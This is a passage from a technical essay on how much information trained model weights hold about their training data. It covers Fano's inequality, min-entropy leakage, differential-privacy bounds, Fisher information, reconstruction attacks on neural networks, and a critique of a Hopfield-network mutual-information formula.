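Brown and colleagues also assume that clusters are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect a weaker result to hold without this assumption, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't tell them apart. A language model may often be able to tell them apart. After training on enough recipes, for example, it could learn that the ingredients help to predict the method and that the number of visitors to the page doesn't. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the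 Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also describes it as unclear how far Brown and colleagues' settings apply to more typical datasets.

People have extracted personal addresses and other apparently irrelevant details from language models. This proves that the models retained such details, but not that accuracy required retaining them.

The minimum also applies only to the extent that a model does well on rare clusters. A model that guesses on them needn't retain anything. If a model with 8 billion parameters holds 4 bits per parameter, it has room for 32 billion bits, or about 2 bits for each of 15 billion training documents. If good predictions on a rare document required 10,000 bits about it, the model could retain enough for at most 3.2 million documents, or 0.02% of them. Either such a model predicts poorly on most rare documents, or real text requires far less memorisation than weakly correlated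 Gaussian clusters do.

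## 2009–2026: from bits held to records reconstructed

A model with room for about 2 bits per training document can't hold most of those documents in full. But that average isn't enough to determine how likely it is that someone could recover a particular writer's text, because the same number of bits can be almost harmless or can reveal a whole record.

### The chance of guessing a number

Suppose a training record contains a random nine-digit number X. There are a billion possibilities, so the number has 29.9 bits of entropy. If the weights W hold 5 bits about it, someone who reads them is still uncertain about 24.9 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this remaining uncertainty into a limit on the chance of a correct guess. For M possible values,

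H(X | W) ≤ H(E) + P(error) × log₂(M − 1),

where P(error) is the chance that the guess is wrong and H(E) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question of whether it is wrong.

This follows from counting the bits needed to tell someone the true number after they have made a guess. Telling them whether the guess was right takes H(E) bits on average. If it was wrong, picking out the correct value from the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. The message removes all the remaining uncertainty, so on average it can't be shorter than H(X | W).

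H(E) is at most 1 bit, so P(error) is at least (24.9 − 1)/29.9, or 80%. The chance of guessing the number is therefore at most about 20%. (Using the exact value of H(E) lowers this to 19%.)

Some learners reach this limit. If a learner stores the correct number in 19% of its training runs and a random wrong number in the rest, its weights hold 5 bits about the number. Another learner might use its 5 bits to record which of 32 equal ranges contains the number. That leaves 31 million candidates, so the chance of guessing correctly is about 3 in 100 million. The mutual information is the same for both learners, but the chance of a correct guess is about 6 million times higher for the first.

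### Min-entropy leakage

In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith made this objection to the use of mutual information in software security. The Aarhus University lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his example of two short programs that read a random secret and publish information about it. If the secret is 64 bits long, the first, all-or-nothing program publishes the whole secret when it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second, nine-bit program always publishes the last nine bits.

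According to *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013), the all-or-nothing program leaks 8.17 bits of mutual information and the nine-bit program leaks 9, so the nine-bit program is slightly worse by this measure. Yet the all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time, while someone who sees the nine-bit program's output has one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest. The average number of bits leaked therefore doesn't determine the risk to the secret's owner.

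Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. The min-entropy leakage is

log₂ (chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output / chance before).

For the all-or-nothing program, the chance of a correct guess rises from 2^(−64) to 2^(−3), a leakage of 61 bits. For the nine-bit program, the leakage is 9 bits, as before. The two learners that each have 5 bits of mutual information with a nine-digit number have min-entropy leakages of 27.5 and 5 bits. *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* (Smith, 2011) surveys the theory that grew out of this proposal. Maximal leakage, which measures how much the weights can help someone guess any fact about the dataset, is based on the same idea.

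Min-entropy leakage has a similar weakness, because it considers only a single guess. A program that always publishes all but the last three bits of the secret also leaks 61 bits. This leaves eight candidates, so an attacker who can make eight attempts will always succeed. If a single wrong attempt sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program is more dangerous, because the attacker can tell from its output when to try. Later versions of the theory let the analyst specify what each kind of guess is worth.

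Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, defend mutual information. They study federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging weights instead of data. Guessing in one attempt, they argue, is the right test for a cryptographic key, whereas someone who reconstructs a dataset wants a good approximation to all of it. They prove that if the data D consists of d numbers, the average squared error per number of any reconstruction is at least

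e^(2h(D)/d) × e^(−2I(D; W)/d) / (2πe),

where h(D) is the entropy of the data in the form used for continuous quantities, and both h(D) and I(D; W) are in nats. For independent Gaussian numbers with variance v, the limit is v × e^(−2I/d). One bit of information per number is then enough to reduce the error to a quarter of what guessing the mean would give.

This limit is also an average, so it can hide training runs that copy all the data. If a learner copies its data in an eighth of its runs and stores nothing in the rest, the average error is seven eighths of v.

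### Bits that nobody can extract

Fano's inequality and Tan and colleagues' formula allow the attacker unlimited computing time. In practice, the weights could determine a record without giving anyone a feasible way to recover it. Suppose they contain only a cryptographic hash of the record, a 256-bit code that a fixed procedure computes from it. If the record is a random string of 200 bits, the hash almost certainly identifies it, so the weights hold nearly all 200 bits. But for a good hash function, nobody knows a much better way to find the string than trying the 2^200 candidates. If the record is instead a nine-digit number, a computer can try all billion candidates in moments.

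Ordinary training doesn't compute hashes, but Goldt and colleagues found signs of a similar gap in Hopfield networks. Cryptographers describe such cases with computational entropy, which measures how random a secret appears to anyone with limited computing power. In *Computational Entropy and Information Leakage*, Fuller and Reyzin (2011) study how leaks reduce this entropy.

Mutual information therefore sets only an upper limit on recovery. Nobody is likely to recover all of a long random record if the weights hold few bits about it, however powerful their computer. Recovery may be easy or practically impossible when the weights hold many bits, and only a successful attack can show that it is feasible.

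### Limits from differential privacy

A developer can limit the information about each record in advance by training with differential privacy. With privacy parameter ε, changing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, derive a limit on mutual information from this. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than ε, so its average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can't exceed ε nats either. A closer calculation shows that the average is also at most ε². The information that the weights hold about a record can't exceed the largest such divergence between two possible values of the record, so

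I(W; Z_i | all other records) ≤ min(ε, ε²) nats,

where Z_i is the record in question. For a factor of two, ε is 0.69 and the limit is 0.48 nats, or about 0.7 bits. It holds for any distribution of the data.

The limit assumes the attacker already knows every other record. Cuff and Yu point out that this can hide a risk when records are correlated. If a telephone number appears on 1,000 web pages and each page is a separate record, someone who knows 999 of the pages learns nothing about the number from the last one. The conditional information is then zero, even if the weights contain the number. Differential privacy still gives some protection for the pages as a group, but the factors multiply. With ε = 0.1 per page, the factor for all 1,000 pages is e^100, which is too large to be a useful limit.

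*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2023) combines a privacy guarantee with Fano's inequality to limit how often an attacker can guess a record. If ε is 3.47, then e^ε is 32 and the weights can hold at most 5 bits about a nine-digit number. By Fano's inequality, the chance of guessing the number is then at most 19%. Applying the guarantee directly, without mutual information, gives a much tighter limit. Strict differential privacy multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 32, from one in a billion to 32 in a billion. A learner that stores the whole number in 19% of runs satisfies the limit on mutual information but violates the privacy guarantee.

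Neural networks seldom come with the strict guarantee. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each record can contribute to a training step and then adds Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise, the ratio between the two probabilities has no absolute maximum, so analysts often use Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the ratio. A parameter α sets how heavily the largest ratios count. At α = 1 the average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and as α grows the guarantee approaches the strict one. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give a limit that, for M equally likely values, comes to (e^ε/M)^((α−1)/α). For a nine-digit number and ε = 3.47, the limits are:

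| Guarantee | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Rényi, α = 1 (by Fano's inequality) | 19% |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.018% |
| Strict differential privacy | 0.0000032% |

For a given amount of noise, ε increases with α, so an analyst has to look for the α that gives the lowest limit.

A given ε protects much better against guessing a long secret than against membership inference, which has a yes-or-no answer. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022) note in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* that with ε = 2, an attacker could be right about membership up to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the same strict guarantee, the chance of guessing a nine-digit number is at most about 7 in a billion.

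Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi tested their limits on an attacker's success with two kinds of secret. One was which of three versions a patient had of a gene that affects the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Always guessing the most common version is right 36.7% of the time. They trained a linear model to predict doses and added noise to its weights. At a noise level that left the predictions reasonably accurate, ε was about 2, but the limit was only about 43%. Their attacks, including one that used everything in the dataset except one patient's gene, stayed below the limit.

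The other secret was a single random token, out of 50,256 possible tokens, in a sentence about someone's credit card number. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on this sentence with DP-SGD, then looked for the token whose probability had risen most. At ε = 6, the limit on the attack's success rate was about 50%, but the actual rate over 1,000 trials was much lower. They suspect that a more precise calculation of the mutual information would close much of the gap.

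For numerical data, a guess can be nearly right, so Guo, Karrer and colleagues limit the squared error instead. They treat the unknown record as a quantity to estimate and the trained model as a noisy measurement of it. Suppose the record is one number between 0 and 100, such as an age, and training satisfies Rényi differential privacy with α = 2 and ε = 2. Any unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average over training runs, then has a squared error of at least

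100² / (4(e² − 1)) = 391,

which is a typical error of about 20 years.

### Fisher information about a record

Differential privacy gives every record the same guarantee, based on the worst case. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, calculate a separate figure for each record. They use Fisher information to measure how the distribution of trained weights responds to a small change in the data, whereas Gaussian estimates of message length used it to measure how a network's predictions respond to its weights. They define the Fisher information loss η as the square root of the Fisher information in the direction where it is largest. By the Cramér–Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of a value in the record has a variance of at least 1/η².

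For example, suppose an attacker sees the average of 100 numbers plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising one of the numbers by 1 moves the average by 0.01, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so η is 0.1 and any unbiased estimate of that number has a standard deviation of at least 10. An attacker who knows the other 99 numbers can reach this limit by multiplying the noisy average by 100 and subtracting them. This also multiplies the noise by 100, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 10. Without noise, η would be infinite and this attacker would recover the number exactly.

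The calculation assumes that training includes random noise, so that the weights have a smooth probability distribution. It also assumes that the attacker knows all the other records, although the limit covers attackers who know less. Its most restrictive assumption is that the estimate is unbiased. A biased estimate can beat the limit. If the 100 numbers come from a distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of 1, guessing the mean without using the model gives an average squared error of 1 instead of 100.

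Hannun and colleagues computed η for linear classifiers of handwritten digits and of photographs of planes and cars, with each image reduced to 20 numbers between −1 and 1. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the average η for the photographs was 0.26 in one type of model and 0.32 in another. At an η of 0.26, an unbiased estimate of the data has an error of at least 3.8, which is larger than the range of the data. Halving the noise standard deviation would double η.

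The differences between images are more useful than these absolute values. η was lowest for typical images, such as plainly written 1s and small planes against a blue sky, and highest for unusual ones. Some images that the model fitted well also had a high η, so a low training loss doesn't show that a record is safe. In tests on the warfarin data, patients with the highest η were much more vulnerable to attacks that tried to infer their gene variant than those with the lowest. Hannun and colleagues made η nearly equal across records, with little effect on accuracy, by repeatedly training the model with less weight on the exposed records.

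Guo, Karrer and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and compared it with their limits from differential privacy. For a classifier of zeros and ones with 99.95% accuracy, differential privacy gave a minimum squared error of only 0.02 per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The limit from Fisher information was above 1 for every training image. But that limit again covers only unbiased estimates, and a biased estimate can have a smaller error. Guessing medium grey for every pixel, for example, gives an error of at most 0.25.

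They then reduced the noise to a thousandth of its previous level and tried a real attack, which Balle and colleagues had devised for linear and logistic models. When such a model is at its optimum, all the records' contributions to the gradient, plus a known penalty term, add up to zero. An attacker who knows every record but one can therefore calculate the missing record's contribution, which is the image multiplied by a number. The equation for the model's constant term gives that number. Without noise, the attacker recovers the image exactly.

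Guo, Karrer and colleagues ran the attack 10,000 times with different noise. It recovered the images with the highest Fisher information almost perfectly and failed on those with the lowest, so the measure ranked the images well. But for some hard-to-reconstruct images, the error was below the supposed minimum, probably because the attack's estimates were biased.

For convolutional networks trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the Fisher limit was still at least 0.1 per pixel at a test accuracy of 64%. Computing the limit requires second derivatives, which Guo, Karrer and colleagues list as an obstacle to using the method on larger models.

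### Sensitive features instead of pixels

An average error over all pixels can miss what matters about a picture. Balle and colleagues give the example of an attacker who recovers the number plate from a photograph of a car but gets the background wrong. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) lets the analyst choose which features of a record to protect, and limits how accurately any attacker can recover them. The limit holds even if the attacker knows all the other records, the distribution of the data and the weights after every training step, and it doesn't require the attacker's estimate to be unbiased.

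Their method uses the same kind of formula as Tan and colleagues', but with the conditional information about one record instead of the information about the whole dataset. For DP-SGD, they calculate an upper limit on this information before training starts, using the amount of noise and the share of records used in each step. They then estimate the entropy of the chosen features from a sample of data. The result is the ratio of the attacker's typical error to the error of the best guess without the model. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't help the attacker.

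The lowest possible ratio depends heavily on the choice of features. If m features are independent Gaussians with equal variance and the weights hold γ bits about the record, it is 2^(−γ/m). With 5 bits, that is 0.97 for 100 features but 0.03 for a single sensitive feature, because all 5 bits might describe that feature.

Bourne and Allison tested the method on four sets of images. With ε = 8, the lowest possible ratio for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it was still 0.51 with ε = 16. The classifier was then 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. The ratio was 0.59 with LPIPS, which compares images by features that a neural network detects and is closer to human judgements of similarity.

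The average errors of real attacks stayed above these limits, but the errors for some individual images were below them. The guarantee covers only the average over the population, so an attacker could reconstruct particular records, or those of a particular group, more accurately than the limits imply.

They also compared DP-SGD with a hypothetical mechanism in which every bit helps the attacker. It publishes the index of whichever of 2^γ fixed representative images is closest to the record. At the same number of bits, this gave much better reconstructions than attacks on DP-SGD. Most of what the noisy weights reveal is therefore less useful for reconstruction than the bit count would allow.

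All of these limits require noise in training. Developers normally train large language models without adding noise for privacy, so for those models the calculations give no limit beyond the size of the weights.

### Reconstructing images from the weights

The attacks on linear models solve a few equations exactly, which isn't possible for a network with hidden layers. For such networks, Balle and colleagues train a second network to do the reconstruction. The attacker knows the released weights, the training procedure and all the training images except one. They add a substitute image to the known ones, train a copy of the original network on the result, and repeat this with many substitutes. The second network learns from these copies to produce each substitute from the corresponding weights. The attacker then applies it to the released weights to reconstruct the unknown image.

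This attack recovered one recognisable training image at a time from classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. One of the classifiers had about 55,000 weights. Reconstructions were much better when the attacker also knew the initial random weights, as they would if the developer had started from a public model. The attacker didn't need to know the order in which training had used the images, and the substitute images could come from a different source.

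Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic and use it to test defences, since a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones. DP-SGD prevented accurate reconstruction even with values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference. The attack shows that the weights and all the other images together are enough to reconstruct the missing one closely, but not that the weights alone reveal anything about it.

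Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images without knowing any of the training data. They trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on 500 images each. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the other separated odd from even digits. Both classified every training image correctly, and their accuracy on new images was 77.6% and 88.0% respectively. The attacker had only the weights and the network's architecture, and assumed that pixel values lie in the usual range.

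The attack relies on a theorem about where gradient descent ends up. If a network of a suitable type trains for long enough after fitting all its data, its weights approach, up to an overall scale, a solution of

W = Σ_i λ_i y_i ∇f(W; x_i).

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its label (+1 or −1), and ∇f(W; x_i) describes how the network's output for that image changes with each weight. The multipliers λ_i are never negative, and are zero except for images on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the two classes. In a classifier without hidden layers, ∇f is the image itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training images.

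The attacker starts with 1,000 images of random noise, half for each label, and gradually adjusts the images and their multipliers until the right-hand side matches the known weights. Each weight gives one equation, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights. Its 500 colour training images of 32 by 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million unknown values, so there are more equations than unknowns. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights also take up more than ten times as much space as the images.

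For each network, Haim and colleagues show the best 45 reconstructions beside the closest training images. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes the result as dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training samples. Images away from the margin don't affect the equation, so the attack can't recover them. Haim and colleagues found the matching images by searching the training set. An attacker without it would need another way to tell which of the 1,000 candidates were real.

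More than one set of images can satisfy the equation, so solving it isn't proof of success either. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studies all such sets, which include the true training set. Haim and colleagues had already noted that an attacker can get other solutions by adding images with a multiplier of zero, or by duplicating some images and adjusting their multipliers. Extra knowledge, such as what real photographs look like, can help an attacker choose between these solutions.

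Later researchers extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes and to other training losses. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) did this for images of up to 32 by 32 pixels. Others applied the attack to models built on top of an existing network. According to *ImpMIA*, as of October 2025 these attacks worked only for datasets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly for simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the equation for membership inference, an easier task, by testing which images from a pool of candidates fit it best.

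Large language models don't meet the conditions for Haim and colleagues' attack. The theorem behind the attack excludes networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and are standard in language models. It also requires training to continue until the loss is almost zero. The attack would also have too few equations, since a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens has nearly 2,000 tokens for each equation. People have instead recovered training text from language models' outputs.

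## 2024–2025: mutual information in a Hopfield network, and why the formula does not carry over to language models

In a Hopfield network trained with the Hebb rule, each weight is a sum with one term per stored pattern. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (Fan and Mysore, 2024) uses this sum to derive an approximate formula for the mutual information between a group of weights and one of the patterns. Earlier capacity figures, such as 0.138 patterns per unit, measure how many patterns a network can recall, whereas this formula measures how much information the weights hold about a pattern.

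### The information in one weight

Let N be the number of patterns and d the number of units. Each pattern x is a list of d log-normal numbers, which are positive numbers whose natural logarithms follow a Gaussian distribution. Most are small and a few are very large, which is roughly how firing rates vary across neurons in the brain. The assumption also simplifies the algebra, because the product of two values from a pattern is log-normal too. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms, and the sum of two jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian.

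The weight between units i and j is

w_ij = Σ_k x_i^k x_j^k,

where k runs over the N patterns. A sum of log-normal quantities isn't itself log-normal, and its distribution has no simple formula. Fan and Mysore therefore use the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which comes from communications engineering and which *Orthonormal polynomial expansions and lognormal sum densities* (2016) traces back to 1934. It replaces the sum with a single log-normal variable that has the same mean M₁ and variance M₂. The logarithm of this variable has variance and mean

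σ_w² = ln(1 + M₂/M₁²) and μ_w = ln M₁ − σ_w²/2.

Now suppose someone learns pattern l. Its contribution to the weight becomes a known number, which shifts the distribution of the weight without changing its shape. All the remaining uncertainty comes from the other N − 1 patterns. Fan and Mysore write w/l for the sum without pattern l and approximate it in the same way. The entropy of a log-normal variable is μ + ln σ plus a constant, so subtracting the uncertainty that remains from the original uncertainty gives

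MI = (μ_w − μ_w/l) + (ln σ_w − ln σ_w/l),

in nats.

For example, let every logarithm have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. The logarithm of a product then has a variance of 2, so the product has a mean of e = 2.72 and a variance of (e² − 1)e² = 47.2. Both add up over the patterns, and the approximation gives:

| Patterns in the sum | μ | σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.929 | 0.536 |
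| 10 | 3.056 | 0.494 |
| 29 | 4.268 | 0.199 |
| 30 | 4.305 | 0.193 |

With 10 patterns, the difference in μ is 0.127 and the difference in ln σ is −0.041. The weight therefore holds roughly 0.085 nats (0.12 bits) of information about each pattern. With 30 patterns, it holds roughly 0.022 nats (0.03 bits) about each.

As N grows, the sum comes to resemble a Gaussian and the formula approaches 1/(2N) nats. Bu and colleagues' calculation gives the same value for one record in the average of N numbers, because in both cases each pattern or record accounts for one Nth of the variance and the others act as noise. As with that average, the information would be infinite for someone who already knew the other patterns.

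The approximation is rough when the values vary widely. *On the Approximation of the Sum of Lognormals* (2015) tested it on sums of 12 log-normal variables that typically varied by a factor of about 2, and found that it matched only part of the distribution. The products in the example above typically vary by a factor of about 4. Matching more moments wouldn't necessarily help, because different distributions can share all the moments of a log-normal one. Fan and Mysore prove that, under some technical conditions, the error disappears as the spread of the logarithms shrinks to zero, but they don't bound the error for a given spread. In their 2025 NeurIPS abstract, they said that they had derived the mutual information analytically. By April 2026, they were calling the formulas "analytical approximations".

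### Groups of weights

For n weights, the formula becomes

MI = Σ (μ_w − μ_w/l) + ½ ln |Σ_w| − ½ ln |Σ_w/l|.

The first sum runs over the n weights. Σ_w is the covariance matrix of their logarithms, and Σ_w/l is the same matrix without pattern l. The vertical bars denote the determinant, which measures how large a region the weights' plausible values fill. It is small when the weights are strongly correlated, because one then largely determines the others. Fan and Mysore must also assume that the weights are jointly log-normal, which doesn't follow from each weight being log-normal individually.

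In the example with 10 patterns, two weights with no unit in common hold 0.246 bits about a pattern, exactly twice as much as one weight. Two weights that share a unit hold 0.249 bits. The shared unit makes the noise from the other patterns correlated, so looking at both weights together cancels part of it. Information that appears only when several weights are combined is called synergy.

Synergy can be much stronger. Suppose a network stores two patterns and someone reads the four weights around a ring of units 1, 2, 3 and 4. To test a candidate pattern, they subtract its products from the weights. If the candidate is one of the stored patterns, the remainders are products from the other one, and so

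w₁₂ × w₃₄ = w₂₃ × w₄₁

holds exactly. A wrong candidate will practically never pass this test. The four weights therefore hold infinite information about each pattern, although any three of them hold a finite amount. The formula agrees, because the determinant of Σ_w/l is zero. If the logarithms of all values in a pattern are equal, all the weights are equal too. Both determinants are then zero and the formula is undefined. Fan and Mysore expect the approximation error to grow with the correlation between values even before this point.

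The simulations evaluated the formula for networks of 20 units, with 2 to 50 patterns and groups of 1 to 20 weights. The means and correlations were chosen at random, 1,000 times with the same correlations for all patterns and 1,000 times with different correlations for each pattern. The results show how the formula behaves, but they were not compared with an independent estimate of the mutual information.

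The information about a pattern fell roughly as 1/N, with fitted exponents of −1.18 when the patterns shared their correlations and −0.97 when they didn't. Fan and Mysore take this as evidence of distributed coding, in which every weight holds a little about every pattern, rather than particular weights specialising in particular patterns. But the Hebb rule makes every pattern contribute to every weight, so the result doesn't show whether weights specialise in networks trained differently.

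The information grew slightly faster than linearly with the number of weights n, with fitted exponents of 1.07 and 1.05. In a further 20,000 random settings, the average information per weight rose by about 0.001 nats for each weight added to the group. Fan and Mysore conclude that the weights together hold more information than the sum of what each holds individually. They warn that pruning the weights with the least individual information might therefore remove more information than expected.

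This trend, in which n weights hold about 0.001n² nats about a pattern, can't continue. The 499,500 weights in a network of 1,000 units would hold about 250 million nats, or 250,000 for each number in the pattern. Fan and Mysore expect the growth to level off, and cite research in which synergy dominated only in groups of fewer than about 200 neurons. They couldn't test this for large groups of weights because it would take too much computing time.

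### Storage and recall

Fan and Mysore also estimate how many patterns a whole network could store. They round the exponent for n to 1.1. A network of d units has about d²/2 weights, so the information grows as d^2.2. A pattern consists of d numbers, so recording it to a fixed precision takes an amount of information proportional to d. Dividing the network's information by the amount per pattern gives a capacity that grows as d^1.2, whereas the number of patterns a Hopfield network can recall grows only in proportion to d.

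The evidence for d^1.2 is weak. The 95% confidence intervals for the two exponents are 0.99 to 1.16 and 0.97 to 1.14. Both include 1, which would make storage grow in proportion to d, as recall does. The argument also requires the information about each pattern to fall exactly as 1/N. The fitted exponents from one set of simulations, −1.18 and 1.07, would make the number of patterns grow as d^0.97, and those from the other set would make it grow as d^1.13.

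Fan and Mysore argue that their conclusions depend on trends, so errors in individual values don't matter much. But they also expect the error to grow as √n, and an error that grows with n could turn a true exponent of 1.0 into a fitted one of 1.1. The fit also uses at most 20 of the network's 190 weights.

Fan and Mysore explain the difference from recall with the data processing inequality. The network recalls patterns only through its weights, so it can't recall more information than the weights hold. That reasoning is sound whatever the exponent is. However, the recall limits they cite for comparison apply to patterns of +1s and −1s. Log-normal values are all positive, and a network of ±1 units couldn't represent them.

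There is stronger evidence of a gap between storage and recall for Gaussian patterns. Leuzzi, Patti and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *A quantitative analysis of a generalized Hopfield model*, studied networks of ±1 units in which a share p of each pattern's values are Gaussian and the rest are ±1. The number of patterns that such a network can recall is

0.138 (1 − p)² per unit.

A network of 1,000 units can therefore recall 138 patterns if all the values are ±1, and about 34 if half of them are Gaussian. If all the values are Gaussian, the number of patterns it can recall grows more slowly than the number of units. In simulations, Leuzzi and colleagues found slightly higher limits, such as 0.053 patterns per unit instead of 0.050 when 40% of the values were Gaussian, but the same dependence on p.

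They attribute the failure to symmetry. Replacing two Gaussian patterns x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 doesn't change the sums of products, so the new pair gives exactly the same weights. The new pair is also just as probable as the old one, because mixing Gaussian patterns in this way preserves their distribution. No one could tell from the weights alone which pair the network had stored, even with unlimited computing power. The same replacement doesn't work for ±1 patterns, because the mixtures would contain values such as 0 and √2.

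Yet the weights still hold a great deal of information about the Gaussian patterns. If there are fewer patterns than units, the exact weights reveal whether a candidate pattern was stored, just as they do for ±1 patterns. In this case the mutual information is infinite and membership inference is easy, but reconstruction is impossible. (Leuzzi and colleagues find that recall still works if the number of patterns grows more slowly than the number of units. The network then settles into the signs of the pattern's values, which is the closest that ±1 units can come to it.)

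Their result doesn't confirm the exponent of 1.2. Log-normal patterns don't have this symmetry, since a difference such as x − y usually contains negative values.

### Applying the formula to a language model

Fan and Mysore suggest that two neighbouring layers of a deep network could be treated as a Hebbian network. They speculate that distributed coding and synergy occur there too, but have not tested this.

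The formula gives a plausible number for a language model, but this is no evidence that it works for one. For large N, each weight holds 1/(2N) nats about each of N patterns, or half a nat (0.72 bits) in total. For 8 billion weights and 15 billion documents, that comes to 0.38 bits per document. Measurements based on compression give a few bits per weight, which isn't far off 0.72. But the formula would give 0.72 bits per weight for any large model and any large dataset, because it assumes that every document contributes equally to every weight.

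The formula's first assumption is that the weights are an explicit sum over the data. Gradient descent also adds up contributions from the training text, but each contribution depends on the current weights, and therefore on all the earlier text. A sentence that the model already predicts well barely changes the weights, whereas the Hebb rule adds the same products regardless of how well the network already recalls the pattern. No one has a formula for the distribution of the weights that gradient descent produces.

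It isn't known whether the Hebbian formula overestimates or underestimates the information in weights trained by gradient descent. For recall, estimates based on the Hebb rule are known to be too low for some networks trained with other rules. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (Blümel, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of 100 units in which each unit receives its correct value during training, as well as the input from the other units. The training rule adjusts the weights to maximise the information about the unit's output that both sources provide. In tests that started from the correct pattern, these networks could hold 1.59 patterns per unit, compared with 0.14 for the Hebb rule.

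The formula also assumes independent patterns, but web text is full of copies and near-copies. If one of the 10 patterns in the earlier example appears five times in the data and the other nine appear once each, the approximation gives 0.72 bits per weight about the repeated pattern and 0.09 about each of the others. Treating the 14 items as independent patterns would give 0.08 bits per weight for each, or 0.40 for the five copies together, which underestimates the information about the repeated pattern. The error should have the same direction in a language model, but its size is unknown because gradient descent makes smaller changes for text the model has already learned.

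Adding up the information the weights hold about each document can instead overstate the total. If two documents are identical, the weights hold the same information about both, so the sum counts it twice. Similar documents cause a subtler problem, because much of the information about one also comes from the others. Fan and Mysore's formula measures excess memorisation because it treats the distribution of each pattern as known, but nobody knows the distribution of web text.

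The formula also assumes log-normal values. Fan and Mysore defend this by pointing out that a smooth, reversible transformation of the data doesn't change the mutual information, so the formula could apply to images or sounds if the brain converts them reversibly into log-normal firing rates. But no such transformation exists for text, because tokens come from a finite set, and a smooth, reversible transformation can't turn a finite set into a continuous range. A model does convert each token into a list of numbers, but there are still only as many such lists as possible tokens.

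The weights can't hold more bits about a passage than its text contains, but the formula has no such limit. For some groups of weights it gives infinity, as in the ring of four units. It can therefore be far too high for large groups of weights, while for a single weight it could be too high or too low.

A Hebbian network also has only one layer, and the values of a pattern directly set the weights between its units. A language model has dozens of layers, and all but the first take as input activations that earlier layers have computed from the text. These activations change as the earlier layers learn. If Fan and Mysore's formula worked for two neighbouring layers, it would measure how much information the weights between them contain about those activations. When a layer's weights depend on the text only through the activations, the data processing inequality makes that amount an upper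 limit on the information they contain about the text.

But the sum of the figures for separate layers isn't a reliable total for the model. Two layers may hold the same information, which would make the sum too high. They may also hold information that appears only when the layers are combined, which would make the sum too low.

Finally, a Hebbian sum is the same whatever order the patterns come in, whereas a language model's weights depend on the order of its training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to texts from later in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this tendency to test whether one model derives from another. They took a sample of the original model's training texts and compared the order in which it had seen them with the probabilities that the other model gives them.

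The effect on any one text is faint but becomes clear over many texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had made by further training the open Pythia and OLMo models, which have 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tests. An independently trained Pythia model showed almost no correlation with the order of another model's training data.

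A formula that leaves out the order of the training data is therefore likely to overestimate memorisation of text from early in training and underestimate it for text from near the end. Hopfield's network with capped weights also tended to lose its earliest patterns. It is not known whether the formula's total is too high or too low.

### Attention and modern Hopfield networks

Most language models are transformers, whose central mechanism, attention, closely resembles a Hopfield network. Attention lets the model look up relevant parts of the text it is processing. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that attention performs the same calculation as one update of a "modern" Hopfield network with continuous values.

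Let X be a matrix whose columns are the stored patterns, and let ξ be the network's current state, also called the query. The update is

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ).

The network measures how well the query matches each pattern by taking their dot product, then multiplies each result by a constant β to get a scaled match. The softmax function raises e to the power of each scaled match and divides by the total, which gives shares that add up to 1. The new state is the average of the patterns, weighted by these shares. With three patterns and scaled matches of 8, 2 and 1, the shares are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%, so a single update almost exactly reproduces the best match. If several patterns match about equally well, the result is a blend of them.

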